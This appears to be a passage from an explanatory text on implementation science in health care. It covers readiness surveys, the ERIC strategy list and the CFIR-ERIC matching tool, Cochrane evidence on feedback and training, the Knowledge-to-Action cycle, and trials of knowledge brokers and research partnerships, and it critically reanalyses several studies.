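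Early studies could not show whether readiness comes before success or follows from it. *The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores* cites a review that found only four studies relating readiness to organisational outcomes, three of them in business. All four measured readiness and outcomes at the same time, so people may have reported high readiness because the change was already going well.

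Later studies often have the same weakness. Of the 47 that Caci and colleagues reviewed, 40 measured readiness only once, and four did so only after implementation. In one study, staff from 20 British health service organisations recalled how ready they had been for a patient safety programme. Those who thought the programme had achieved more also remembered being more ready, but hindsight alone could explain this link.

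In *Ready, set, go!*, Van Houtven, Drake and colleagues (2023) used ORIC to survey managers at American veterans' medical centres after the health service had endorsed a training course for family caregivers. They then recorded which centres delivered the course within a year of the announcement, and 51 of the 63 analysed did. Adopters and non-adopters had similar readiness scores, but with only 12 non-adopters, the study could easily have missed a difference.

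Among the adopters, centres with higher scores started sooner. The odds ratio for being in the earlier half was 2.57 for commitment (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 5.95) and almost the same for confidence. At an odds ratio of 2.57, a 50% chance of starting early would become 72%, with a confidence interval of 53% to 86%. Only one manager answered for each centre, so the study measured managers' opinions of readiness, which staff may not have shared. A manager who had already planned the course would probably have reported high readiness.

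Two Swedish studies from 2026 reached different results using versions of E-Ready, a questionnaire on readiness for digital tools that also asks about resources and management support. *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation* (Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues, 2026) followed ten labour wards that introduced a digital record for monitoring births. Before the launch, 282 staff answered the questionnaire, a response rate of 31%. The researchers then used 750 records over nine months to measure fidelity, meaning how much of the expected information staff had entered. For the core parts of the record, they report median fidelity of 85.1% in the three wards with the highest readiness, 83.5% in the middle four and 81.6% in the lowest three (p < 0.001).

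That p-value greatly overstates the evidence. Assigning each questionnaire respondent their ward's average fidelity reproduces the published medians and quartiles exactly, so the test appears to have treated ten wards as about 280 separate cases. Comparing the ten ward averages directly gives a correlation of 0.48 (p = 0.16). The plain averages for the high-, middle- and low-readiness groups are 85.5%, 85.0% and 79.2%, which suggests that low readiness may be a warning sign but that high readiness is little better than middling readiness. One of the three readiest wards had the third-lowest fidelity. Ten wards are too few to confirm any of these patterns or rule them out.

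Fagerström, Festin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption*, found no significant relationship between organisational readiness and early adoption. They surveyed 83 nurses at 37 child health centres that were introducing an app to prevent obesity, then counted the families each nurse registered in the first 19 weeks. None of the six dimensions of readiness significantly predicted registrations after adjusting for the number of visits, the nurse's experience and the starting date. The closest was readiness among colleagues, where each extra point was associated with about 10% more registrations (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 20%, p = 0.05).

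The study may also have been a poor test of Weiner's theory. The theory concerns changes that people have to make together, but each nurse usually worked alone and decided individually whether to offer the app. Nineteen weeks was also a short period, since 41% of the nurses had not yet registered any families.

Readiness scores have failed to predict outcomes elsewhere too. Caci and colleagues describe a study of veterans' facilities in which no ORCA scale predicted whether a facility provided services designed for American Indian and Alaska Native veterans. In a study of nine children's rheumatology clinics, readiness was highest at clinics that were still preparing and low at those that had started or withdrawn. Starting may have shown staff how hard the work was. Van Houtven and colleagues cite a trial at low-wage workplaces in which commitment fell even as the effort put into health programmes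 rose. If readiness changes this much once work begins, a score taken before launch may soon be out of date.

Fagerström and colleagues cite two more encouraging studies. In one, schools with higher readiness delivered a smoking prevention programme more faithfully. In the other, specialist clinics with higher readiness found a medication programme more acceptable and feasible, but this result concerns opinions of the programme, not its delivery. Good leadership could also raise both readiness and fidelity, in which case raising the readiness score by other means might not improve fidelity. To find out, researchers would have to raise readiness at some randomly chosen sites and compare their later performance with that of the other sites.

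### When a readiness score is worth collecting

The 2022 revision of the CFIR dropped readiness from the list of determinants, because rating a clinic's readiness as a barrier alongside its resources and leadership partly counts the same problems twice. But readiness is not an implementation outcome either, because a team can be committed and confident before it has done anything. In the Outcomes Addendum, Damschroder and colleagues therefore placed it between determinants and outcomes, as an antecedent assessment like acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility, but noted that researchers did not agree on its role.

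On this view, a low confidence score at one clinic shows managers that staff expect trouble, but not whether the cause is a lack of rooms or training, or a previous project that went badly. Someone still has to ask about the causes, with the CFIR or in a staff meeting, because the remedy depends on them. Weiner suggests, for example, that creating a sense of urgency may help when staff are complacent but not when they are uncertain what to do.

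A survey is most likely to be worthwhile when a change needs many people to cooperate and the answers could alter the plan. A health service introducing the talking therapy at 20 clinics could use ORIC to decide which clinics to visit before the launch, and repeat it a few months later. It should survey the staff whose work the change affects, not just the manager, and look at the spread of answers in each group as well as the average. A survey would be harder to justify if every clinic had to start on the same day with the same support regardless of the results. No study described here establishes a minimum score for going ahead, so the health service would have no good reason to refuse the therapy to a clinic because it scored 3.2 instead of 3.8.

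## Choosing implementation strategies to fit the barriers

Interviews or a readiness survey may show that staff lack feedback, time or confidence, but managers still have to choose a strategy to address the problem. They have many options, and researchers have often used several names for one strategy or one name for several. The Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change (ERIC) project set out to give the field a common list of strategies.

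The project started with 68 strategies that an earlier review had collected from research on health and mental health care. *A refined compilation of implementation strategies* (Powell, Waltz and colleagues, 2015) describes how 71 experts revised them in three rounds. In the first two, the experts commented online on names and definitions and proposed five additions. In the third, 40 experts voted on the 21 disputed definitions in an hour-long web meeting, where a definition needed 60% approval. They replaced 17 of the definitions and kept all five additions, which brought the list to 73.

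Almost all the experts worked in the United States, and nearly two-thirds had ties to the VA. Powell and colleagues did not consider how well each strategy works, because they wanted to record the full range of options, so inclusion on the list means only that experts recognise a strategy.

In *Use of concept mapping to characterize relationships among implementation strategies* (2015), Waltz, Powell and colleagues then had 35 experts sort the strategies into piles and rate each strategy from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The researchers grouped strategies that the experts often put in the same pile, then merged and adjusted the groups through discussion until nine remained.

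| Group | Strategies | Example | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use evaluative and iterative strategies | 10 | Audit and provide feedback | 4.19 | 4.01 |
| Provide interactive assistance | 4 | Provide clinical supervision | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| Adapt and tailor to context | 4 | Promote adaptability | 3.59 | 3.30 |
| Develop stakeholder interrelationships | 17 | Identify and prepare champions | 3.47 | 3.64 |
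| Train and educate stakeholders | 11 | Conduct educational meetings | 3.43 | 3.93 |
| Engage consumers | 5 | Involve patients and family members | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| Support clinicians | 5 | Remind clinicians | 3.23 | 3.06 |
| Utilize financial strategies | 9 | Alter incentives | 2.86 | 2.09 |
| Change infrastructure | 8 | Change record systems | 2.40 | 2.01 |

The experts gave their highest ratings to work that a project team can do itself, and their lowest to changes in payment and infrastructure, which usually need a decision from higher up. Ratings of importance and feasibility were closely correlated (r = 0.7). Perhaps the feasible strategies are more important, but the experts may also have hesitated to rate a strategy as important when they had no power to carry it out.

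Later teams have adapted the list for new users. Yakovchenko, Chinman and colleagues (2023) interviewed frontline staff to refine the wording of surveys based on the list (*Refining Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change (ERIC) strategy surveys using cognitive interviews*). *Spanish translation of the Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change (ERIC) compilation* gives the strategies' names and short definitions in Spanish.

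### Matching strategies to barriers by expert vote

A planner with a list of barriers and a list of 73 strategies needs a way to match them. In *Choosing implementation strategies to address contextual barriers*, Waltz, Powell and colleagues (2019) turned each of the 39 constructs in the original CFIR into a short description of a barrier and asked experts to pick and rank up to seven ERIC strategies for it. Of the 435 people they invited, 169 took part. Each participant covered about six barriers, so each barrier had answers from about 26 people.

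The result is a spreadsheet called the CFIR-ERIC matching tool. The user marks the barriers found in an organisation. For each strategy, the spreadsheet adds up the percentages of experts who chose it for those barriers, then ranks the strategies by total.

The experts disagreed widely. Together they named an average of 47 different strategies per barrier. If 26 people had each picked six strategies, they would have named six in total if they agreed perfectly and about 65 if they picked at random. At least half of the experts chose the same strategy for only 21 of the 39 barriers. The other 18 include relative advantage, relative priority and leaders' engagement, all of which separated strong from weak hospitals in the MOVE! study.

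Waltz and colleagues think much of the disagreement arose because the descriptions stated a barrier without its cause. One participant, asked what to do about unsupportive champions, wanted to know whether the champion was resisting the change, was getting in the way while trying to help, or did not exist at all. The experts may also have disagreed because several strategies would work equally well.

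Adding up percentages also favours general strategies over specific ones. Waltz and colleagues applied the tool to seven barriers from the telephone coaching study. "Identify and prepare champions" came first with a total of 248%, although most experts chose it for only two of the barriers. For a lack of incentives, 71% of experts chose "Alter incentive/allowance structures", but it came joint seventh because few of them chose it for any other barrier. A user who reads only the top of the ranking could miss the best strategy for a particular barrier.

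*Comparing the CFIR-ERIC matching tool recommendations to real-world strategy effectiveness data* (Yakovchenko, Lamorte and colleagues, 2023) describes three other studies in which champions also came first. They came first again in *A qualitative analysis to identify implementation strategies*, a 2026 study of a guideline on stopping unnecessary medicines. Advice that hardly changes between projects is not very useful for tailoring strategies to each project's barriers.

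### From a barrier to a specified strategy

Implementation Mapping makes planners work out the cause of a barrier before they choose a strategy. It grew out of Intervention Mapping, a method for designing health promotion programmes that, as *Implementation Mapping* explains, already included a step on getting programmes used. *Development of an implementation strategy for a workplace smoking cessation program* sets out its five tasks:

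1. Find out who will have to adopt and deliver the intervention, and what they need.
2. State what each of them must do and what influences whether they do it.
3. Choose a method of changing each influence, and a strategy that puts the method into practice.
4. Write the protocols and materials.
5. Evaluate the implementation outcomes.

Suppose doctors at a clinic refer only 15% of eligible patients to the talking therapy, and interviews show that nobody tells the doctors how they are doing. The matching tool lists this barrier as a lack of feedback on progress. Of the 25 experts who answered, 15 chose tools for monitoring quality and 14 chose audit and feedback, which means measuring people's performance and showing them the results. A planner using only the matching tool might just order monthly reports.

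A planner using Implementation Mapping would first ask why the lack of feedback matters. Suppose the doctors estimate their own referral rates at about 60%. They think they are already doing what the clinic wants, so the planner wants each doctor to know the true figure. Feedback should work here by showing doctors the gap between their practice and the target, which those who accept the target will then try to close. If the doctors had guessed 15% and explained that the therapists had no free appointments, they would have learned nothing new from the same feedback.

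The planner can check each step of this mechanism by finding out whether the doctors read the report, believe it, want to improve and are able to. If referrals do not rise, the planner can see which step failed.

The planner also has to describe the strategy precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. Proctor, Powell and McMillen (2013), in *Implementation strategies*, cite a calculation that varying just five features of audit and feedback gives 288 versions of it. They recommend naming and defining a strategy, then specifying seven elements, which the table applies to the clinic. The table's last column comes from *Implementation strategies to improve statin utilization in individuals with hypercholesterolemia*, a review that checked how fully researchers had described 258 strategies for increasing the use of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

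| Element | Invented example | Share of the 258 strategies that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: who delivers the strategy | A senior doctor whom the others respect | 98% |
| Action: what the actor does | Gives each doctor a one-page report and discusses it for ten minutes | 100% |
| Target: what the strategy should change | Each doctor's knowledge of their own referral rate | 95% |
| Timing: when it happens | From the third month after the therapy starts | 59% |
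| Dose: how often and how much | Once a month for three months | 52% |
| Expected outcome: the implementation outcome it should affect | Penetration, measured as the share of eligible patients referred | 9% |
| Justification: why this strategy | The doctors overestimate their rates, and trials support feedback | 6% |

Researchers nearly always reported who did what, but almost half left out how often they did it. The figure for justification is low partly because the reviewers counted only arguments that cited an implementation framework or similar guidance. The low figure for expected outcomes has no similar explanation, and when a study omits those outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the strategy did what its designers wanted.

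Planners can combine these tools. In *Implementation mapping to plan for a hybrid trial*, researchers interviewed 31 people about a programme for HIV clinics in Philadelphia, sorted the barriers with the CFIR, chose strategies from the ERIC list and linked each to a theory of behaviour change. This also took two stakeholder meetings, whereas the spreadsheet ranks strategies as soon as the user enters the barriers. No study described here compares the results of the two approaches.

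### How much the main strategies change practice

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research, has pooled randomised trials of several common strategies. The table shows each strategy's median percentage-point gain in the share of patients who received the recommended care, compared with patients whose clinicians did not get the strategy.

| Strategy | Trials in the review | Evidence behind the median | Median gain | Middle half of results | Search ended |
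|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 177 trials | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | June 2020 |
| Educational meetings | 215 | 65 comparisons | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 | November 2016 |
| Educational outreach visits | 69 | 28 trials | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | March 2007 |
| Local opinion leaders | 18 | 18 trials | 12 | 6 to 14.5 | 2011 or earlier |

The first row comes from the 2025 update of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues). The median gain means that 27 more of every 1,000 patients who should receive a treatment get it. At least a quarter of the results showed no gain, while the best quarter showed gains of at least 86 patients per 1,000. The average gain, 6.2 points, is higher than the median because a few trials had large effects and the average gives more weight to larger trials.

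Getting the desired care to more patients can do little to improve their health. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* found that meetings raised the share of patients who received the desired care by a median of 4 percentage points, but improved patients' outcomes by a median of only 0.1 points, or one patient in 1,000. The review gives an average gain in care of 6.79 points with a confidence interval of 6.62 to 6.97, which looks far too precise for results that vary so much. An interval of roughly 4.5 to 9 would be more realistic, given their spread.

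In an outreach visit, a trained person goes to clinicians' workplaces to discuss a practice. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* found consistent gains in prescribing (median 4.8 points, middle half 3.0 to 6.5) and more variable gains in other care, such as screening tests. Opinion leaders are respected colleagues who promote a practice. SUPPORT Summaries (2016) reports individual results for them ranging from a 15-point fall to a 72-point rise. These figures are out of date, since Cochrane has repeated the review behind them with a search up to July 2018.

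The 13.1% gain from reminders that Balas and Boren cited comes from 33 studies, all of preventive care, where a reminder is for one simple act. Reminders may therefore do less for more complicated care.

The table can't be used to rank the strategies, because the trials covered different practices and began from different levels of performance. A hospital that already treats 95% of its patients correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points. Many of the trials also combined strategies. In the feedback review, 56% of the groups studied got education as well. Direct comparisons are a better guide, but there are few of them. In eight trials that compared outreach with another strategy, usually feedback, outreach did slightly better. The experts who rated the ERIC strategies favored feedback, giving it 4.40 for importance and outreach 3.10.

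The estimated benefit of feedback has fallen as research has accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* notes that Cochrane's 2003 review found a median gain of 7 points in 47 studies, compared with 2.7 points today. The reviews used different methods, so the drop does not prove that feedback has become less effective, but it gives planners a reason not to rely on early results.

Feedback design seems to matter. Effects were larger when a report covered the individual's own practice rather than the team's, compared it with top performers' practice, came through a local colleague the person knew, and included a plan of action. Comparison with the average made no clear difference, perhaps because about half of recipients learn that they are already above it. Effects were smaller when feedback was repeated, which surprised the reviewers. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between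 trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them. For example, teams may have repeated their feedback because the problem was stubborn. Trials that directly compared different kinds of feedback do support showing people how their peers perform and helping them act on the most important problems first.

### Whether tailoring to barriers improves results

Most of the tools described so far are based on the assumption that a strategy chosen to fit the local barriers will work better than one chosen without assessing them. Waltz and colleagues call this assumption "foundational, though unproven". They quote a review by Baker and colleagues, who concluded that tailored strategies can be effective but that the effect is "variable and tends to be small to moderate". Cochrane describes the effect of audit and feedback, tailored or not, in similar terms.

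In Australian emergency departments, the barrier-based strategy for stroke failed, and the one for head injuries clearly improved only one of three practices. Cochrane's review of educational meetings found that programmes in which clinicians identified barriers improved care less than other programmes. This finding may be due to chance, because the analysis was exploratory and tested many features at once. Alternatively, planners may have looked for barriers mainly where they expected care to be hard to improve.

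The most encouraging evidence comes from Yakovchenko and colleagues, who studied the VA's effort to improve care for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), particularly regular checks for liver cancer. They identified ten barriers through focus groups with staff from 95 sites and took the matching tool's top 20 strategies for addressing them. They then surveyed sites for two years about which of the 73 strategies they were using. Of the 20 recommended strategies, 14 (70%) were each associated with significantly more cancer checks in at least one year, compared with 21 of the other 53 (40%). If the tool had picked its 20 strategies at random, there would have been about a 3% chance of a difference this large.

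This still does not show that tailoring works. Sites chose their own strategies, and a site with more staff or keener managers may both use more strategies and check more patients. Sites used the recommended strategies no more often than other strategies, so the study did not compare tailored sites with untailored ones. The tool also left out the most widely used strategy, pooling patient records in data warehouses, which about three-quarters of sites used and which was associated with more checks in both years. Staff had described the existing data systems as a strength, but the tool accepts only barriers as input, so it could not use that information.

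Researchers have offered several explanations for the modest results. The people interviewed may name the wrong barriers, or planners may guess which strategy fits each barrier, as the disagreement among Waltz's experts suggests. Several strategies may also work about equally well against the same barrier, in which case careful matching would add little.

A direct test would assign some clinics to a tailored strategy and others to a standard one of equal intensity, but detecting a small advantage would take a very large trial. Suppose tailoring raised the share of patients treated correctly from 50% to 53%, and researchers checked 100 patients in each clinic. If the intracluster correlation, a measure of how much patients at the same clinic resemble one another, were 0.05, they would need about 260 clinics in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

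### Whether several strategies work better than one

The evidence for combining strategies is somewhat stronger. In the feedback review, trials that added more strategies had larger effects, and the reviewers conclude that the effects can add up. In the review of educational meetings, programmes that used more behaviour change techniques also tended to improve care more. Waltz and colleagues describe a study of 80 VA sites introducing new hepatitis C drugs. The sites used an average of 25 ERIC strategies each, and those that used more started more patients on treatment.

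All three findings come from comparing different trials or sites, and a well-funded team can afford both more strategies and better ones. Adding techniques also does not guarantee success, since the Australian stroke strategy used 27 techniques and still failed.

Combining strategies makes most sense when several barriers each block the result. If the doctors at the clinic do not know their referral rates and the therapists have no free appointments, feedback or extra appointments alone may achieve nothing, but the two together could raise referrals sharply. If the only problem is that doctors overestimate their rates, adding a lecture to an effective report would probably help little. Researchers could tell these cases apart by randomly assigning clinics to feedback, extra appointments, both or neither.

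A more effective strategy may also cost too much. Suppose feedback costs $20,000 and gets 27 more patients treated, and adding outreach visits costs another $60,000 and gets 20 more treated. The combination does better than feedback alone, but each of the additional 20 patients costs $3,000, compared with about $740 for each of the first 27. Few studies would let a manager make this comparison, because researchers rarely measure implementation cost.

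## Linking researchers and practitioners

Feedback, training and reminders are used once someone already wants a clinic to adopt a particular practice. Before that, someone has to bring the research to the clinic's attention, and sometimes the clinic has a question that no researcher has studied. Researchers can send out their findings, an intermediary can pass knowledge between researchers and practitioners, or the two groups can do the research together.

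The best way to link researchers and practitioners depends on what stops practitioners from using research. Spohn, Boland and colleagues (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Making Evidence Useful, Usable, and Used*, treat adoption as a series of hurdles, in which evidence must be useful and usable before anyone uses it. Sending findings out suits a clear result that practitioners would welcome and could apply as it stands, such as a safer dose of a familiar drug. An intermediary makes more sense when the research exists but practitioners cannot find it, judge it or see how it applies to them. Joint research is worth the extra trouble when existing studies do not answer the practitioners' question, such as why patients who speak little English drop out of a clinic's talking therapy.

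The terms for moving research into action are confusing. *Lost in Knowledge Translation* (Graham, Logan and colleagues, 2006) reports that 33 research funders in nine countries used 29 of them. "Knowledge transfer" often suggests a one-way process from researchers to users, although many people who use the term mean a two-way process. "Knowledge exchange" means that researchers and decision makers solve a problem together, starting with the choice of research question. The term assumes that the two groups have separate cultures and that neither fully understands the other.

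### The Knowledge-to-Action cycle

Graham and colleagues mapped the whole process in their Knowledge-to-Action framework. A funnel at its centre represents the creation of knowledge. Individual studies of varying quality go in at the top. Researchers combine them in systematic reviews and turn the results into tools such as guidelines and decision aids. At each stage they can adapt their work to its users, for instance by studying problems that practitioners have raised.

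The action cycle surrounds the funnel and covers putting the knowledge to use. Graham and colleagues based it on steps common to many theories of planned change. Their text lists eight steps, but later authors usually count seven phases because they combine the first two.

| Phase | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Identify a problem and select relevant research | Few depressed patients recover, and a guideline recommends the talking therapy |
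| Adapt the knowledge to the local context | The clinic rewrites the examples in the manual for its mostly elderly patients |
| Assess barriers to its use | Interviews show that doctors overestimate how many patients they refer |
| Select, tailor and carry out strategies | A senior doctor gives colleagues monthly feedback |
| Monitor use | The clinic counts referrals and completed courses |
| Evaluate outcomes | It compares its patients' recovery with recovery at similar clinics |
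| Sustain use | A manager checks referrals every year and looks for new barriers |

The order of the phases is flexible. A team can start from a new guideline and then check whether its own practice falls short, and it may go back to look for barriers it missed if referral figures are disappointing. The CFIR and the ERIC list can supply the content of the third and fourth phases. The second phase is easier to forget. Graham and colleagues quote Huberman's remark that research "is not used as a can opener is used" to make the point that people seldom apply general knowledge without checking and adjusting it first.

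Monitoring also requires deciding what counts as use. Research can change what people know or think (conceptual use) or what they do (instrumental use). People can also use it to gain power or profit (strategic use). For example, a minister may look for a study to defend a decision already made, which is not the use most researchers hope for.

Far more people cite the framework than follow it. In *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice*, Field, Booth and colleagues (2014) found 146 papers that reported using it. Sixty-two did little more than cite it, and only ten used it throughout the design, delivery and evaluation of a project. All ten covered at least five of the seven action phases and two covered all seven, but none applied every phase of both the cycle and the funnel. Only three of the ten took any steps to sustain the use of the knowledge.

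*Trainee-led research using an integrated knowledge translation or other research partnership approaches*, a review of partnership studies led by research trainees, also found little work on sustaining use. Thirty-four of the studies dealt with adapting knowledge to its context, 11 with choosing and carrying out strategies, and only one with sustaining use. A trainee's project may end before anyone can see whether the use lasts. Field and colleagues also warn that authors may have carried out phases they did not report. Their review did not examine whether projects that follow the cycle succeed more often, so the cycle's main proven use is as a list of work to plan for.

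### What knowledge brokers and boundary spanners do

A knowledge broker is an intermediary who helps researchers and practitioners understand each other's aims, and helps practitioners find, judge and apply research. Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues (2009), in *A description of a knowledge broker role*, note that groups, organisations and even countries can also be brokers. "Boundary spanner" is a broader term for anyone who regularly works across two organisations, such as a hospital nurse who also teaches at a university. The nurse may pass on research in both directions without having the job title of broker.

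Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers*, reviewed 22 studies of brokers in health-related settings and found that they filled three roles:

- As *knowledge managers*, they search for studies, assess their quality and summarise them for a particular audience.
- As *linkage agents*, they find people who are working on the same problem and bring them together.
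- As *capacity builders*, they teach staff to find and appraise research themselves.

Brokers usually combined the roles, and also did administrative work such as keeping mailing lists and organising meetings. Because the job changes with each client's needs, two trials of "knowledge brokering" may test quite different interventions.

### Seven emails and a knowledge broker

Many Canadian organisations had created broker posts on little more than anecdotal evidence. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) tested the idea in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*. They invited all 141 of Canada's public health departments, and 108 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 36 departments to each of three groups for a year. They wanted the departments to use research on promoting a healthy body weight in children.

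- The *registry* group had access to a website with seven systematic reviews and short summaries of what each meant for public health work.
- The *messages* group had the website and also received seven weekly emails, each with a link to one of the reviews and its summary.
- The *broker* group had the website, the emails and one-to-one help from a broker, who got in touch at least once a month, offered to visit for a day or two and ran regional workshops.

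Dobbins and colleagues expected the broker to have the largest effect. Their main outcome was managers' rating, from 1 to 7, of how much research had influenced a recent decision. All three groups reported an increase, with no significant difference between them. The second outcome was how many of the 11 policies and programmes supported by the reviews each department had in place. The averages below are calculated from the estimates in the paper.

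| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Messages | 5.5 | 6.9 | +1.4 |
| Broker | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.5 |

The messages group gained 1.67 programmes relative to the registry group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97), while the broker made no significant difference. This is odd because the broker's departments received the same emails. If the emails worked, the broker must have cancelled their effect. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that training in research skills may have slowed decisions down, or that a complicated intervention may have weakened a simple message.

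Chance may also explain part of the messages group's gain. The group happened to start about one programme below the others, and a group with an unusually low score tends to score higher the next time. A rough adjustment for the starting levels, using the variation reported in the paper, cuts the group's advantage over the registry group to about 1.1 programmes, with a confidence interval from about zero to 2.3.

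The results also depended on how much a department valued research. Departments that valued it less gained the most programmes when they had a broker, while those that valued it highly did best with the emails and may have lost programmes with a broker. Managers who value research may need only the right summary, while others need someone to show them how to use it. But Dobbins and colleagues had predicted that departments with a weak research culture would improve less, and they looked at several organisational characteristics, so the pattern needs confirming in another trial.

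The test of the broker was weak. One full-time broker served 30 departments, or about eight working days for each over the year, including preparation. About 15% of the departments in the broker group did not engage at all, and another 15% engaged only a little. The data were also weak. One person reported on all of a department's programmes, often with limited knowledge of other teams' work, and in 30% of departments a different person answered the second survey.

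Even so, the systematic review *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* included five randomised trials, and only this one found a significant difference in practice between its groups.

### Brokers in later studies

Bornbaum and colleagues found only two studies rigorous enough to help answer whether brokers work. One was the Canadian trial. In the other, Russell and colleagues used brokers to encourage physiotherapists to adopt four assessment tools. The physiotherapists reported that they knew more about all four tools and used three of them more, and that these gains lasted a year. Russell's brokers worked inside the clinics, whereas the Canadian broker was an outsider. Bornbaum and colleagues think this difference may matter. An insider knows the clinic's routines and is there when a question comes up.

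Sarkies, Robins and colleagues tested another outside broker in 45 hospitals and hospital networks in Australia and New Zealand (*Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination for influencing healthcare resource allocation*, 2021). Research supported providing less weekend physiotherapy and similar care on general wards and more in rehabilitation units. One group carried on as usual, one received written recommendations, and one received the recommendations and had access to a broker through webinars, telephone and email. After a year, three of the organisations that received only the recommendations had moved partly into line with them, but none of those offered a broker had moved closer.

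This trial cannot show whether the broker helped. It had 14 to 16 organisations in each group, not the planned 25. The confidence interval for the broker's effect ran from about −7,000 to +7,000, on a scale where 3 would be a very large effect, so it rules out neither a large benefit nor a large harm. By chance, eight of the 14 organisations in the broker group already followed part of the recommendations at the start, compared with one of the other 31.

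Only two of the 14 organisations took part in more than two webinars, and managers most often stayed away because they wanted to make the decision internally. Nobody obliged them to engage with the broker, according to *Translating evidence into practice*, a study of the same managers. Sarkies and colleagues therefore doubt that a longer programme would have helped. They also cite a trial by Minian and colleagues, in which a remote broker was no better than generic emails at getting staff on a stop-smoking programme to help patients with their mood.

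An Australian trial called EMBRACE tested whether on-site brokers in homes for elderly people could bring the prescribing of psychotropic drugs, which affect the mind, closer to a guideline. Under the protocol, *Evidence-based Medication knowledge Brokers in Residential Aged CarE (EMBRACE)*, the homes' operators would employ the brokers, who would draw up a plan for each home and update it every quarter. Ea, Bell and colleagues report in *Turning evidence-into-action* that the trial, in 19 homes, compared brokers with staff education by pharmacists and with distributing the guideline alone. Practice moved closer to the guideline under all three strategies, with no significant difference between them.

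Monash University's news release, *Systems-level approaches crucial to translating research into aged care practice*, presents the trial as evidence that such approaches can significantly improve how well homes follow guidelines. The comparison gives little support for that claim, because distributing the guideline was not measurably worse, and prescribing might have improved without any of the three strategies. However, the trial included only 19 homes, so it could have missed a real advantage for brokers. Interviews with staff suggest that brokers did better when they involved the home's leaders early and became part of the team.

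### Doing the research together

In integrated knowledge translation, the people who will use the research take part in it from the start. They help choose the question, interpret the findings and plan how to apply them. According to *Let us be heard*, these projects typically follow a framework such as the Knowledge-to-Action cycle to move knowledge into practice. Developers of new Australian guidelines use a modest version of this approach. Monash University says they consider from the outset whether their recommendations will be acceptable and feasible.

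A research-practice partnership is an arrangement between researchers and an organisation, often a university and a school district, to study the organisation's own problems. It is meant to outlast any one project. Suppose a district finds that children who change schools during the year fall behind in reading. The researchers may want to test a general theory of reading, while the district wants to know whether to pay for tutors next year. They could agree to study whether six weeks of tutoring after a move helps, and use a lottery to decide which children get it first, which would give the researchers a fair comparison. The results would help the district decide about tutors.

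Control of the data is harder to settle. The district holds the test scores and has to protect the children's privacy, so the researchers can analyse only what it releases. Before there are any results, the partners should agree on which records the researchers may use, who else may see them and whether the researchers may publish findings that embarrass the district. It is reasonable to let the district read a draft and correct mistakes, but if it could forbid publication, the partnership's other papers would be hard to trust because readers would see only the results it had approved.

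A partnership that depends on one keen head of department and one professor may end when either of them leaves. Bornbaum and colleagues describe brokers who tried to prevent this by asking for protected staff time and by encouraging managers to include the use of research in performance appraisals. *Tapping into the power of coproduction and knowledge mobilisation* points out that an organisation with a single appointed broker likewise depends on that person's skills, contacts and preferences. Sharing the work across a team reduces this dependence, but each member then needs time for it.

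### Whether taking part leads people to use the results

One argument for joint research is that people will more readily use findings they helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) offers a useful test of this. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to things like letters to residents. Although the cities had evidence from their own communications, they adopted a tested version in only 27% of cases.

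The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message that the city already sent. Neither the strength of the evidence nor the main features of the city strongly predicted adoption. A city that has improved its usual reminder letter can keep sending the new version, but a completely new letter needs someone to take on an extra task. DellaVigna and colleagues identify this kind of organisational inertia as a leading explanation. The study did not compare these cities with others that had only read about the trials, so adoption might have been even lower if the cities had not taken part. The lesson for partners is to decide before a trial begins who will carry on with the new version if it works.

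*Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* describes a more encouraging trial in six health policy agencies in Sydney. The one-year programme, SPIRIT, combined staff training, feedback, a course for leaders and exchanges with researchers. Staff became more confident in their research skills, and leaders reported better systems for using research. The evidence on actual use is weaker. Staff reported more "tactical" use, which seems close to the strategic use described by Graham and colleagues. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the contact with researchers.

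*Tailored interventions for inappropriate psychotropic drug use in nursing home residents* reports a trial in which involving staff in research did not change prescribing. The programme combined participatory action research, in which the people who work in a place help to study and change what happens there, with outside coaching and a plan tailored to each home. After eight months, scores for inappropriate prescribing hardly differed from those in homes that had carried on as usual (a difference of 0.56 points, 95% confidence interval −2.4 to 3.6).

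Practitioners can still make research more relevant, even if taking part does not guarantee that they will act on it. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) ran an experiment on how policymakers weigh a programme's cost, effect, political context and evaluation method. Effect size, context and feasibility influenced their recommendations most. Researchers can estimate an effect on their own, but they may need a partner in the city government to tell them whether the city has the staff and political support for the programme.

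### Objections to close collaboration

Sarkies and colleagues object to the cost of brokers, because a health service could spend the same money on treatments that it knows work. If the Canadian broker had earned $90,000 (an invented figure), the salary would have come to $3,000 per department, which is cheap but covers only about eight days of work. Giving each department its own broker would cost 30 times as much, while seven emails cost almost nothing once someone has written the summaries. Defenders of brokers can point out that trials miss some of the benefits. Every study that Bornbaum and colleagues reviewed mentioned subtler effects, such as better communication or the discovery of gaps in the evidence, and some brokers preferred to credit the teams they had helped. That is a fair point, but a funder still needs some way to tell whether a subtle benefit exists.

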